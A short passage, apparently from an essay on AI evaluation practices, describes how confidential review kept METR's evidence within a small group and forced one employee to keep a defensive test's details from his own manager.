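Confidential review avoids some of these costs, but it can spread compartmentalization to the reviewers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the evidence for its report. When the companies cleared the information for release, other experts raised points that the group had not considered. In a separate test of one company's defenses, only one METR employee knew the details, and for three weeks he had to hide what he knew in meetings with his own manager.
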